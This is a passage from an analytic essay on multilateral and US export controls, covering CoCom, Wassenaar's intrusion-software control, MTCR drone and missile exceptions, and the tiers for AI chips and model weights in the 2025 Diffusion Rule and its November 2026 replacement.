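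The Defense Department's worry about diversion was reasonable. In 1994 the American company McDonnell Douglas sold machine tools to a Chinese state company for work on civil aircraft, and GAO reported two years later that some of them had gone to a factory that also did military work. But if a European supplier would have sold China similar machines, an American refusal might have changed little except who made the sale.

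### Whether the veto made CoCom more effective

The machine-tool case is the best argument that CoCom's veto worked. The veto let the United States block German exports to China as well as its own, but once it ended, the United States could block only its own. High-technology trade with China expanded rapidly after 1994, despite an understanding that members would keep Cold War restraints until the new regime was in place. American negotiators considered the veto crucial for keeping members' decisions consistent.

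Restrictions on trade with China also provide evidence for the other side. They were so contentious in the 1980s that CoCom gradually relaxed them, even though every member still had a veto. The United States could have blocked individual sales, but it could not make its allies see China as a threat, and it needed their cooperation on the Soviet Union. The veto seems to have done more to slow the growth of trade with China than to prevent it.

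A veto also applies only to sales that a government knows about and submits for approval. In the 1980s, for example, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making submarine propellers by misdescribing it to their own authorities.

CoCom lost its veto and its common enemy within about three years, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparison with other regimes suggests that agreement on the danger matters more than a veto. The MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group have no veto over members' exports, but Lewis considers both stronger than Wassenaar. Their members accept a "no undercut" rule, under which they should not sell what another member has refused to sell. Lewis's main explanation is that governments find exports for weapons of mass destruction almost impossible to justify but regard ordinary arms sales as routine and often legitimate.

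Another drawback of the veto was that allies resented it enough to get rid of it as soon as they could. Their experience of it also made them suspicious of prior review, which might have given the United States a chance to raise concerns about later sales to China. The veto probably made CoCom stricter, but only for as long as members thought the Soviet Union was dangerous enough to justify tolerating the veto.

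### The intrusion-software control

Under Wassenaar, members argue less about individual sales than about what belongs on the lists. In December 2013 they added a control on tools for "intrusion software", which evades or defeats a device's protections to extract data or run someone else's instructions. Researchers had found that companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists.

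The control covered the systems that an operator uses to create, deliver and communicate with intrusion software, as well as the technology for developing that software. It did not cover the spyware on a victim's phone. If it had, someone with an infected phone might have exported a controlled item by taking the phone abroad.

Security researchers objected because they use many of the same methods as attackers. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a small program that exploits it and sends the program to the company responsible. Under the 2013 wording, the explanation sent with the program could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Publishing the work openly would generally not have required a licence, but publishing a flaw before the company has fixed it would help attackers. The rule therefore most restricted private reporting, which is usually safer.

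The European Union applied the new control from the end of 2014. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. Technology companies and researchers submitted hundreds of pages of criticism, pointing out that a multinational company might need licences for its own security staff to discuss a flaw across borders, or even within one American office if some were foreign nationals. The Department did not adopt the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to ask for changes.

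Members amended the control in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and narrowed the software controls to tools for command and control of intrusion software. A researcher and a spyware company might still have the same exploit, but the rule now depended more on why they were sharing it.

The United States published its own version in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar adopted the original control. It includes an exception for most destinations, but the exception is narrower for government users in some countries. Here too, American officials took a control that named no target and made it depend on the recipient.

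### Russia's veto over new controls

Under CoCom, any member could block another's export. Wassenaar members have no such veto, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change to the lists. Because a single objection can keep an item off the lists, the rule favours whichever member wants the loosest controls.

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used this power to block several additions, SIPRI reports. These include controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Russia also appears to be blocking new members. It obstructs admissions even when applicants meet all the conditions, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in November 2025 in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro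 from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

Russia has an understandable motive for opposing additions to Wassenaar's control list, since other members would probably use them against it. SIPRI notes that Western governments based their trade restrictions on Russia partly on the regimes' control lists. An analysis that WorldECR (2024) summarises suggests that Russia also values its seat as a mark of international status and as a way to ensure that the arrangement is not directed against it. Wassenaar has no mechanism for expelling a member, and Russia would not vote for its own removal.

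The arrangement still works in part. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that members updated the entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites at their December 2025 plenary. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lighting that they no longer considered militarily significant. These are mostly technical adjustments, and the statement mentions no new controls on quantum computers or advanced chips. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and no account of its outcome appeared to be public by 5 December.

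### Matching controls outside the arrangement

Governments that want new controls have begun to adopt them without waiting for consensus. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department imposed controls on quantum, chipmaking and other emerging technologies, together with a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts eleven countries that had already adopted or announced such controls: Japan, Australia and nine in Europe.

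A country qualifies for this exception largely through its own export restrictions. Its government therefore has a commercial reason to match the American rules, because its companies can then import the American items without waiting for a licence. Matching the rules also makes resale to an excluded buyer less likely.

EU member states take part in Wassenaar individually, and the Commission says it has no legal authority to adopt EU-wide controls independently of the regimes, except on cybersurveillance. Some governments therefore acted alone. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden as having their own lists for certain emerging technologies, which differ in wording and coverage. The Commission warned of "forum shopping", in which a company moves an item to a member state that does not control it and exports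 it from there.

To get around the obstacle, the member states told the Commission in May 2025 that all of them had accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". EU law lets the Commission update the common list to match commitments that member states have accepted as members of a regime. The Commission treated those commitments as sufficient in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), even though Wassenaar itself had not adopted the controls.

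The Commission did the same in 2026. The new list combines the regimes' 2025 decisions with additional commitments by member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). It adds more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips. The list took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's guide for exporters, *Check your material master* (2026).

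National lists remain alongside the common EU list. The Commission publishes a compilation of them, and any member state may require a licence for an item on another's list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. This can stop exporters from avoiding one state's controls by exporting from a more lenient one, but only if the more lenient state chooses to require a licence.

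These arrangements get round Russia's veto without restoring the veto that CoCom members had over each other's exports. The participating governments have agreed on many of the items to control, but each still decides its own licences. If they disagree about a Chinese buyer, one can approve a chipmaking machine that another has refused, much as European governments approved machine tools in the 1990s.

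## How the missile regime came to make exceptions for partners

Unlike Wassenaar's members, MTCR partners agreed in advance to refuse almost all exports of the most dangerous items, whoever the buyer is. For decades the United States applied that rule more strictly than the text required. Since 2020 it has loosened its interpretation three times, and its decisions now depend much more on who the buyer is.

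### Why the regime started with the item

Governments had tried judging missile exports by recipient before. In the 1950s and 1960s, both Cold War blocs shared missiles with friends case by case. After the 1973 Middle East war, Henry Kissinger was willing to give Israel intermediate-range Pershing missiles in return for a peace agreement with Egypt, though Israel received the less capable Lance. Tom Karako tells this history in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. In 1978, Taiwan tested a missile allegedly based on Lance technology and on designs from Israel. If so, the American transfer to Israel helped arm Taiwan, another friend, without an American decision to do so.

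In 1982 the Reagan administration adopted a policy of hindering the spread of nuclear-capable missiles. The policy allowed exceptions for friendly countries only with the president's special approval. That same year, the administration opened the talks that produced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

The regime's thresholds come from a Pentagon working group that met in 1983. A staff member at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg, and the group chose 500 kg. It based the 300 km range on a map of Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. Planners there would want to keep launchers well back from the border and still reach targets far beyond it.

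Category I covers complete rockets and drones that meet both thresholds, their major subsystems (such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets), and the related software and technology. It includes satellite launch rockets because they can serve as ballistic missiles with a different payload and guidance. Category II covers other complete rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km, whatever their payload, and many parts and materials that often have civilian uses.

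The strong presumption of denial for Category I exports applies whatever their purpose. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, a government may approve such an export only on "rare occasions". It must first obtain binding undertakings from the recipient government and take responsibility for ensuring that the item serves only its stated use. Governments have more freedom to decide Category II exports case by case, and the strong presumption applies only if they judge that the item is meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

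The flat ban on exporting Category I production facilities is stricter still, because a country that buys a missile factory, rather than a fixed number of missiles, can become a supplier to others.

### How a lightly loaded drone falls into Category I

A manufacturer cannot keep a drone out of Category I just by advertising a small payload. An aircraft can usually carry more cargo if it takes off with less fuel, and the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) still requires governments to consider how much it could carry that way.

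Take an imaginary drone that can lift 1,000 kg of fuel and payload combined. It normally flies with 800 kg of fuel and 200 kg of cameras and weapons, and it covers 4 km on each kilogram of fuel. Its usual range is therefore 3,200 km, with a payload well below the threshold. Now suppose the operator replaces 300 kg of fuel with 300 kg of explosives:

- Payload: 200 + 300 = 500 kg
- Fuel: 800 − 300 = 500 kg
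- Range: 500 × 4 = 2,000 km

If the airframe can bear the heavier load and fuel consumption stays the same, the drone exceeds the range threshold almost sevenfold while carrying 500 kg, so it belongs in Category I. A smaller drone that can lift only 550 kg of fuel and payload could carry just 50 kg of fuel with a 500 kg payload. At the same rate of consumption, it would fly 200 km and stay out of Category I. With a lighter payload it could fly more than 300 km, which puts it in Category II.

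Two other counting rules push drones towards the stricter category. The MTCR's annex handbook (2017), which the US government produces, defines range as the distance of a one-way flight at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude, ignoring outside limits such as the reach of the radio link. A surveillance drone may always return to base and never go more than 200 km from its operator, but its range is still the distance it could fly one way on a full tank.

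These rules made sense for a regime concerned with nuclear delivery, since a drone carrying a nuclear bomb does not need to return. But they also put large reconnaissance drones in the same category as ballistic missiles. The regime does not cover piloted aircraft, although many can carry a nuclear bomb further than a drone can.

### What membership is worth

A country that joins the regime gets a say in its decisions, all of which require consensus, and access to information that partners share about licensing and about intercepting suspicious shipments, but no right to buy controlled items. In return, it is expected to control everything on the common list. According to the MTCR, the "no undercut" rule also requires it to consult another partner before considering an export which that partner has refused.

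In practice, close allies received some exceptions. The regime allowed existing arrangements to continue, including American supplies of Polaris and Trident nuclear missiles to Britain. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has also exported Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all partners.

The United States refused many other friendly countries. *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (Wilson and Swope, 2025) argues that the United States had turned a presumption of denial into a policy of denial, refusing technology even to close allies with no programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It also declined to encourage any space launch programme begun after 1987, including those of other partners, although the guidelines state that they are not meant to impede peaceful space programmes. South Korea, an American treaty ally and a partner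 since 2001, turned to Russia for space launch technology.

### The 2020 decision on slower drones

In March 2018 the United States proposed that the partners treat some Category I drones as Category II if they flew slower than 800 km/h. The partners met for two years without reaching a consensus. Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, blamed some partners for stalling and hinted that Russia was one of them. On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the change alone, as national policy.

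The speed limit was meant to separate drones from cruise missiles, which often fly at a little under 900 km/h. The handbook gives 360 to 640 km/h as typical for other unmanned aircraft. But some cruise missiles fly below the limit, so the policy excluded all cruise missiles, whatever their speed.

Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, argued that this was consistent with the guidelines. He wrote that evidence can overcome a presumption, as it can the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. Partners had treated the presumption of denial as a ban. The United States would still review each sale individually and refuse to export production facilities.

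Ford is right that the guidelines allow exceptions, but his courtroom analogy does less to support his case. A court sets aside the presumption of innocence based on evidence about one defendant, whereas the 2020 policy set aside the presumption of denial in advance for a whole class of aircraft. That is hard to reconcile with approving exports only on "rare occasions".

The policy did not name favoured countries, but the recipient mattered in the review that followed. Ford wrote that a country would tend to rate higher if it had strong export controls, belonged to the main regimes (or followed their rules unilaterally), was a treaty ally, or had a good record with earlier American weapons.

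The Trump administration eased the missile rule in 2020 to meet growing demand, respond to Chinese drone sales and help allies such as South Korea, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That November, the State Department notified Congress that it planned to sell up to 18 MQ-9B drones to the United Arab Emirates. The deal then stalled in talks over a larger package that included F-35 fighters, so easing the rule had removed only one obstacle to the sale. The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy, but Karako says the State Department's procedures for applying it added delays and conditions.

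### The January 2025 memorandum

President Biden signed a memorandum on 3 January 2025, less than three weeks before he left office, that made the recipient's identity an explicit factor in the policy. He directed officials to be more flexible about certain Category I exports to "certain partners with strong export control systems", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). Unlike the 2020 policy, the memorandum applied to military missiles and space launchers as well as drones. It still excluded complete production facilities, and the United States kept a general policy of not helping countries outside the MTCR acquire Category I military missiles.

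Officials told Breaking Defense (2025) that the guidance was meant to help allies build up their space and missile capabilities. It would ease exports of space launchers, precision-guided munitions and technology for developing advanced missiles. The White House also mentioned AUKUS, whose licence exemption leaves out missile technology.

The administration did not publish the memorandum or say which partners qualified. Wilson and Swope infer that Britain and Australia did, because of the reference to AUKUS, and that India probably did, because the national security adviser announced the change while visiting the country. An excluded country could not tell what it would have to fix to qualify. Wilson and Swope asked the next administration to publish the names and the requirements.

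They also advised against requiring membership of the supplier regimes. Israel and Taiwan, for example, are outside the MTCR, and existing members can block an applicant for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Judging countries by the quality of their own controls avoids that problem, but it gives American officials more room to favour countries for other reasons.

Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, criticised the memorandum in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*. He wrote that it loosened four key parts of a policy in place since 1993 and would permit more missile exports to more countries. Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, who had recently served on the National Security Council, replied to such criticism in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*. They pointed out that some countries outside the regime follow its rules anyway, and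 that separate government-to-government agreements would still protect sensitive technology. They also expected allies to tighten their controls to qualify, as Britain and Australia had done for AUKUS.

### Drones as fighter aircraft

On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for piloted fighter aircraft. Officials consider requests for fighters case by case under the general American policy on arms transfers, with no strong presumption of denial.

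The change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, which it had requested that spring. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025) reports that the sale could form part of a $142 billion arms deal announced in May, and lists the United Arab Emirates and countries in eastern Europe among the likely buyers of American drones. An unnamed American official said that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, 2025).

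The State Department called the regime an important part of American security policy, but the 2025 policy departs further from the regime's text than the 2020 decision did. In 2020, Ford accepted that the drones were Category I items and argued that the United States could overcome the presumption of denial. The 2025 policy treats the drones like piloted aircraft, which the guidelines exempt, even though the guidelines list unmanned aircraft by name.

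As written, the new policy covers a type of equipment and does not favour allies. Karako criticises it for covering equipment because he would prefer a policy based on the recipient. In practice it still makes the recipient more important. Once the type of aircraft no longer counts towards a refusal, officials have to decide mainly on the buyer's conduct, its relations with Washington and its ability to protect the technology.

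A review that compares drones with fighters may not be demanding. In September 2026 the State Department approved a possible $24.3 billion sale to Saudi Arabia of F-35s, the most advanced fighter the United States exports (Reuters, *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia*, 2026). If the United States is willing to sell a government the F-35, it will probably not refuse that government an MQ-9 drone on grounds of sensitivity.

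The Commerce Department has since eased its own controls on certain drones and drone parts. The law firm Steptoe explains in *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* that the rule, which took effect on 13 August 2026, was issued partly because similar items were available from foreign suppliers.

### Whether refused buyers went elsewhere

Supporters of the changes argue that American refusals to sell armed drones did not keep them out of the Middle East. Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq, all traditional American partners, have bought Chinese drones, as Dent and Rumley note in *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (2025). Some also arranged to manufacture drones with China. In those countries, the refusals may have encouraged the creation of new producers, which is what the MTCR is most meant to prevent.

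SIPRI's figures, as the press reported them in early 2023, fit this account. Over the previous decade China delivered about 282 combat drones to 17 countries, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France. By September 2025 the leading exporters of armed drones were China, Turkey and Iran, according to Kari Bingen's *MTCR Reform* (CSIS, 2025).

When an American refusal leads a country to buy a similar drone from China, the United States also loses some control. American drones come with limits on use and retransfer, and sometimes with inspections. Karako notes that Chinese drones come without such conditions.

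But the missile rule explains only part of this pattern. Turkey has been an MTCR partner since 1997 and has still become a leading exporter of armed drones. Its best-known model, the Bayraktar TB2, weighs about 700 kg at take-off and carries about 150 kg, far too little for Category I. The strong presumption of denial would not have applied to an American drone of the same size either. American firms lost that part of the market for other reasons, such as price or American caution about arming certain buyers.

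The same objection applies to Karako's claim that Ukraine was flying Turkish drones in February 2022 because of MTCR restrictions on American ones. The restrictions may have kept Ukraine from getting large drones like the MQ-9, but they did not stop the United States from supplying a drone like the TB2. Kuramitsu also cites a Reuters report that the United States withheld large drones from Ukraine because it feared the technology would fall into enemy hands. Officials can still refuse a sale for that reason when they review drones as if they were fighters.

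Chinese drones also seem to have been an imperfect substitute. Saudi Arabia already had them when it asked for more than 100 MQ-9s. It may have wanted better aircraft, equipment that works with American forces or closer ties with Washington. Whatever the reason, the United States had refused to sell it something it valued and could not get from China.

Vaddi and Craft make a different argument for change, that refusing allies conventional missiles could encourage them to build nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan, for instance, face nuclear-armed neighbours and may doubt American protection. With more long-range conventional weapons, they might feel less need for nuclear ones. This reverses the regime's original reasoning, which treated a missile programme as a warning sign of nuclear ambitions. The argument is plausible for countries that mainly fear invasion, but weaker for those that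 mainly fear losing the American nuclear guarantee, because conventional missiles cannot replace that guarantee.

### Black Shaheen and the danger of precedent

The main worry about the American changes is that other partners will make exceptions for their own favoured customers. Britain and France already did this in the 1990s, over American objections.

In 1998 the British and French governments backed the sale of the Black Shaheen cruise missile to the United Arab Emirates by Matra BAe Dynamics, a Franco-British company. The Black Shaheen was an export version of the missile that Britain calls Storm Shadow and France calls SCALP. According to published figures, Storm Shadow has a warhead of about 450 kg and a range of more than 250 km, close to both Category I thresholds. American officials considered the Black Shaheen a Category I missile, but Britain and France maintained that the sale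 was consistent with the guidelines and went ahead.

Without a veto, the United States had no formal way to stop them. The United States itself would later want to supply large drones to the disputed buyer.

Both sides can cite this case. Partners were willing to interpret the rules in their own favour long before the United States set an example, and the regime survived the dispute, so one contested sale need not destroy it. But Britain and France were defending a single export. The American policies of 2020 and 2025 set out general reasons for approving many exports, and other governments can more easily reuse those reasons.

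Close allies seem to have recognised this danger. Several asked the United States not to make the 2020 change, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told the magazine that opposition among the closest American allies was "great and widespread". These allies were among the countries most likely to benefit from looser American rules, so their objections are harder to dismiss as resentment at being left out.

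There is little public record of how other partners reacted to the two changes in 2025, so it is still hard to say whether they have accepted the American interpretation, objected in private or begun to apply it to their own exports.

Van Diepen warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could help justify relaxing them for missiles with conventional warheads. His warning has partly come true in the United States itself. The January 2025 memorandum covers military missiles, and Karako now wants a strong presumption of approval for close allies seeking to buy or build long-range missiles. A bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members, major non-NATO allies and members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

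The direct danger from the drones is less clear. Experts have worried for at least 25 years that a hostile government could turn large drones into cruise missiles or use their technology to build some. The Congressional Research Service notes that two RAND reports, from 2014 and 2018, played down this risk. Dent and Rumley, who support the change, are more concerned that adversaries will study American technology once more countries own it. They want the new sales to come with strict conditions and close oversight.

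### What the regime did to missile programmes

Even strong critics accept that the MTCR has a better record with ballistic missiles than with drones. Karako credits the regime with helping stop or roll back programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil, and with raising costs and causing delays elsewhere. Its thresholds also helped settle which missiles Libya could keep under a 2004 disarmament agreement.

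It is hard to know how much of this the export controls achieved. Iraq lost a war in 1991 and then had to accept UN disarmament. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and its missile programme at around the same time, during the transition from apartheid. South Africa and Brazil both joined the regime in 1995, so the prospect of acceptance by other suppliers may have influenced them, along with the difficulty of buying parts. North Korea and Iran stayed outside the regime, built large missile forces and became missile exporters.

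Karako says the regime had early successes because the United States and its allies dominated the technology and concentrated on a few programmes, and because the missiles in question had a clear link to nuclear weapons. Large drones meet none of those conditions well today. Many countries make them, and most buyers want them for surveillance or conventional strikes. The evidence from drones is therefore a poor reason to loosen controls on the guidance systems and rocket engines that fewer countries can produce.

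It is an even weaker reason to relax the ban on exporting production facilities, which both the 2020 policy and the January 2025 memorandum kept. Karako would relax the ban for close allies, so that Japan and Australia, for example, could produce Tomahawk cruise missiles themselves. They would get the missiles sooner, and American factories already struggle to meet demand. But a government that supplies missiles can withhold spare parts or the next shipment if the buyer breaks its promises, and it loses much of that leverage once the buyer has its own factory.

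## Country tiers for AI chips and model weights

A country with enough advanced AI chips can train powerful models of its own. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of these chips to China. In January 2025 it adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided all countries into three tiers. Four months later a new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it repealed most of the rule in November 2026.

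### From China to the rest of the world

Under the 2022 controls, exporters needed a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send China advanced AI chips or certain machines for making them. BIS expected Chinese military and intelligence services to use the chips to design weapons, plan operations and monitor citizens.

In October 2023 BIS extended the chip controls to other countries of concern. It also began to require a licence for sales to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. An exporter therefore needed a licence to supply a Chinese firm's data centre in Frankfurt, but not a German firm's data centre in the same city.

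These early controls assumed that even a few chips could help a hostile military. The 2025 rule dealt with the danger of large numbers of chips in countries that were not themselves a threat. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that advanced models and the chips to train them could be stolen or diverted anywhere abroad, even in an ally with strong export controls. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries.

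### Who could buy chips

The rule required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. The broadest exception generally let companies based in eighteen favoured partners buy the chips without a licence. These companies had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model that the rule controlled. The partners were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

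The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them.

Every other country, including Poland, Israel, India and Brazil, was in the middle tier. A buyer there could receive a small quantity of chips each year without a licence. For larger orders the exporter had to apply for one, and BIS would presume approval until the country reached a national cap on computing power, then refuse further applications. A government that gave the United States suitable assurances about protecting the chips could have its cap raised by up to 100%.

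Companies could also avoid the national cap by becoming "validated end users". A validated company from the middle tier got its own allowance in each country where BIS approved it. In return, it had to meet standards for physical, cyber and personnel security and show that it could verify its chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers. It also had to stay free of ties to the Chinese military and remove advanced Chinese chips from its supply chain, so the rule used access to American chips to keep Chinese equipment out of foreign data centres.

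Large cloud companies from the United States and the favoured partners could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power within the top tier and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

### Poland's cap in H100 chips

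The rule measured computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which for a chip is roughly its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Poland's cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790,000,000 TPP, the same as every other middle-tier country's. In H100s, that comes to:

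- TPP of one H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- Poland's cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips
- Cap with full government assurances: 100,000 chips

The law firm Perkins Coie also puts the cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The cap covered all three years combined and did not count chips exported before 2025. Faster chips would have used it up sooner. The shipping company TecEx notes that the exception for small orders allowed each buyer 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

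BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that validated companies' chips did not count towards the national cap, so the cap was looser than it looks. One validated company could have had about 40,000 H100s in Poland in early 2025 and 320,000 by 2027, more than six times the cap. A Polish company willing to accept American security conditions could therefore have built very large clusters, though BIS set the allowances to keep each company about a year behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models.

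### The control on model weights

The rule also introduced the first American export control specifically for model weights. It covered closed weights, meaning those the developer has not published, if training the model took more than 10^26 operations. BIS used the amount of computation as a rough measure of capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

BIS treated weights more strictly than chips because weights are easy to copy. It applied a presumption of denial to any recipient headquartered outside the favoured group. A company headquartered in the group needed no licence, even to store weights in a middle-tier country, if the facility was secure enough. A French company could therefore have stored the weights of an advanced American model in a Warsaw data centre, but BIS would probably have refused a Polish company a licence for the same weights.

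The control also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to US rules. But it did not restrict hosted access, so customers in Poland could still use the best American models over the internet. BIS saw this as a way to share the benefits of AI while keeping the weights secure.

Open-weight models were also exempt, as were closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a better one was freely available. At the time, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

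This exemption would have narrowed the control as open-weight models improved. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The control would still have covered those leading models, but American developers could have exported the weights of any model less capable than Kimi K3.

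### Why BIS used tiers, and why partners objected

BIS sorted countries into tiers rather than requiring a licence for every large sale and judging each one separately. It argued that tiers would let officials focus on riskier sales and give companies a three-year plan to work with. It also wanted to keep the largest clusters in countries with a lower risk of diversion and to preserve American leadership in AI.

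It gave two criteria for the top tier. A government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use AI for the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. Officials can check the first by examining a country's export controls. The second is much vaguer, and a country that failed it would have struggled to know what to change.

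Poland, for example, belongs to NATO and, for other dual-use goods, to the A:5 group of closest partners, but BIS left it out of the eighteen top-tier countries. The top tier included ten of the European Union's 27 members, although goods move freely among all of them. A German company that had bought chips under the exception would have needed American permission to resell them to a Polish company.

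The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the rule. Two senior commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits.

EU members issue their own export licences, and some may enforce controls better than others, which could explain why BIS placed them in different tiers. But BIS published no comparison of their controls, so Poland could not tell whether its enforcement or something else had put it in a lower tier.

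Another problem was that the cap was uniform, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Malta. BIS said the caps would let middle-tier countries develop any model short of the frontier. For a small country with few data centres, 50,000 H100s was probably more than enough, but the cap mattered much more to countries that wanted to host large data centres or develop leading models.

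Those countries also had few alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. They argue that other states therefore depend on access that a foreign government can withdraw. A cap on chips makes this dependence harder to escape, even if hosted access stays open.

### Was the rule rescinded in May 2025?

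On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it was abandoning the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. BIS said the rule had "stifled American innovation". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

BIS only promised that month to publish a notice rescinding the rule, and told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* mistakenly says that BIS rescinded the rule that month. The list of eighteen partners was still in the regulations in late July 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). The space below the list for countries that had given assurances was empty.

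For the next 18 months BIS left the rule in the regulations but did not enforce it, and exporters were unsure which parts they could ignore. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to a different section of the regulations, so some exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed too. BIS replied on 31 May 2026 that it was still fully in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO to decide whether the press release announcing the change was itself a rule, the law firm Pillsbury reports.

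BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but had withdrawn it by mid-March (Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026)). A new rule on chips formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule only on 19 November 2026. It removed 4E091, the classification number for model weights, so the export control list no longer has an entry written for the weights of advanced models. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by letter in June 2026.

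### The November 2026 rule

The new rule has no worldwide caps. It restores the earlier licence requirements for countries of concern and adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. The new requirement excludes American-owned companies in those five countries, though exporters must report sales to them. A supplier therefore needs a licence to sell to a Malaysian cloud company but not to its American-owned competitor in the same city.

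Poland is better off than it would have been under the Diffusion Rule, because the new country-based requirements do not cover it. Singapore is worse off than it was before 2025, when it could generally import these chips without a licence, and worse off than it would have been under the Diffusion Rule, which would have presumed approval up to the cap.

The rule also restricts remote access, which the Diffusion Rule had addressed only in part. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several connected sites.

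BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the same announcement. Data centres already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Legally, the rule controls the chips and what their owners do with them. Controlling the remote service itself would still require a law such as S. 3519. The new rule may change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

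### Negotiated sales and conditional sales to China

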